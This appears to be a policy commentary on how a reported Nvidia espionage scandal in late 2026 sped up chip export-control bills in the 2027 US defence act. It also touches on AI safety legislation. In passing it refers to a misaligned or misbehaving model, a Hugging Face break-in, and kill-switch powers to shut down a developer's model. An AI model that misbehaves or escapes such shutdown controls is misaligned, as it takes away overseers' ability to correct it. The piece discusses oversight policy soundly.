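On 29 October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later admitted to an affair with her. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. He says he never believed that she was a spy, and China denies that she was. Megaspeed was already under investigation over whether it had helped get restricted chips into China.

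Congress had been considering limits on chip sales for some time. A year earlier, Nvidia had helped to get the Gain AI Act, one such measure, removed from the 2026 defence act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). Nvidia lost much of its influence because of the scandal, and Republican leaders who had mostly stayed quiet in 2025 now supported restrictions (The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

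The 2027 defence act was a convenient place to put AI security bills. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so a bill attached to it has a much better chance than one that has to pass alone. In August, The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) described proposals on AI, Taiwan and supply chains as part of a broader effort to counter Beijing. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had prepared another.

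On 3 December, the last committee leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, and a recent version would permanently ban sales of the best ones. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking. The Match Act would restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety advocacy group who gave at least a couple of chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. The final text wasn't out yet, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

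Chip controls would do nothing about a misaligned model in an American data centre. They might lengthen the American lead, but according to published descriptions, none of the three bills would require developers to spend that time on safety. Location tracking could eventually help more, because countries that agreed to slow down would need to know where each other's chips were. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommended tracking chips partly to keep them away from terrorists, so Congress may build part of a system for controlling dangerous AI even if its main concern is China.

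The three bills reached this stage five weeks after the first report of the scandal. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, although Lieu wanted his bill passed before the end of the year. This is some evidence that Congress responds faster to a suspected spy than to a misbehaving model. But work on the chip bills had begun long before, and they avoid the argument over state laws that has complicated the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to do more about AI safety, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

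The affair also raises doubts about the Commerce Department, which under the FRONTIER Act would receive incident reports, license verifiers and issue emergency orders. The department shared its proposed conditions for chip sales with Nvidia, which then collected suggested changes from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback on planned chip sale guardrails*. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the changes. A regulator that consults a company so closely about restrictions on its sales might also hesitate to order an American developer to switch off its best model.
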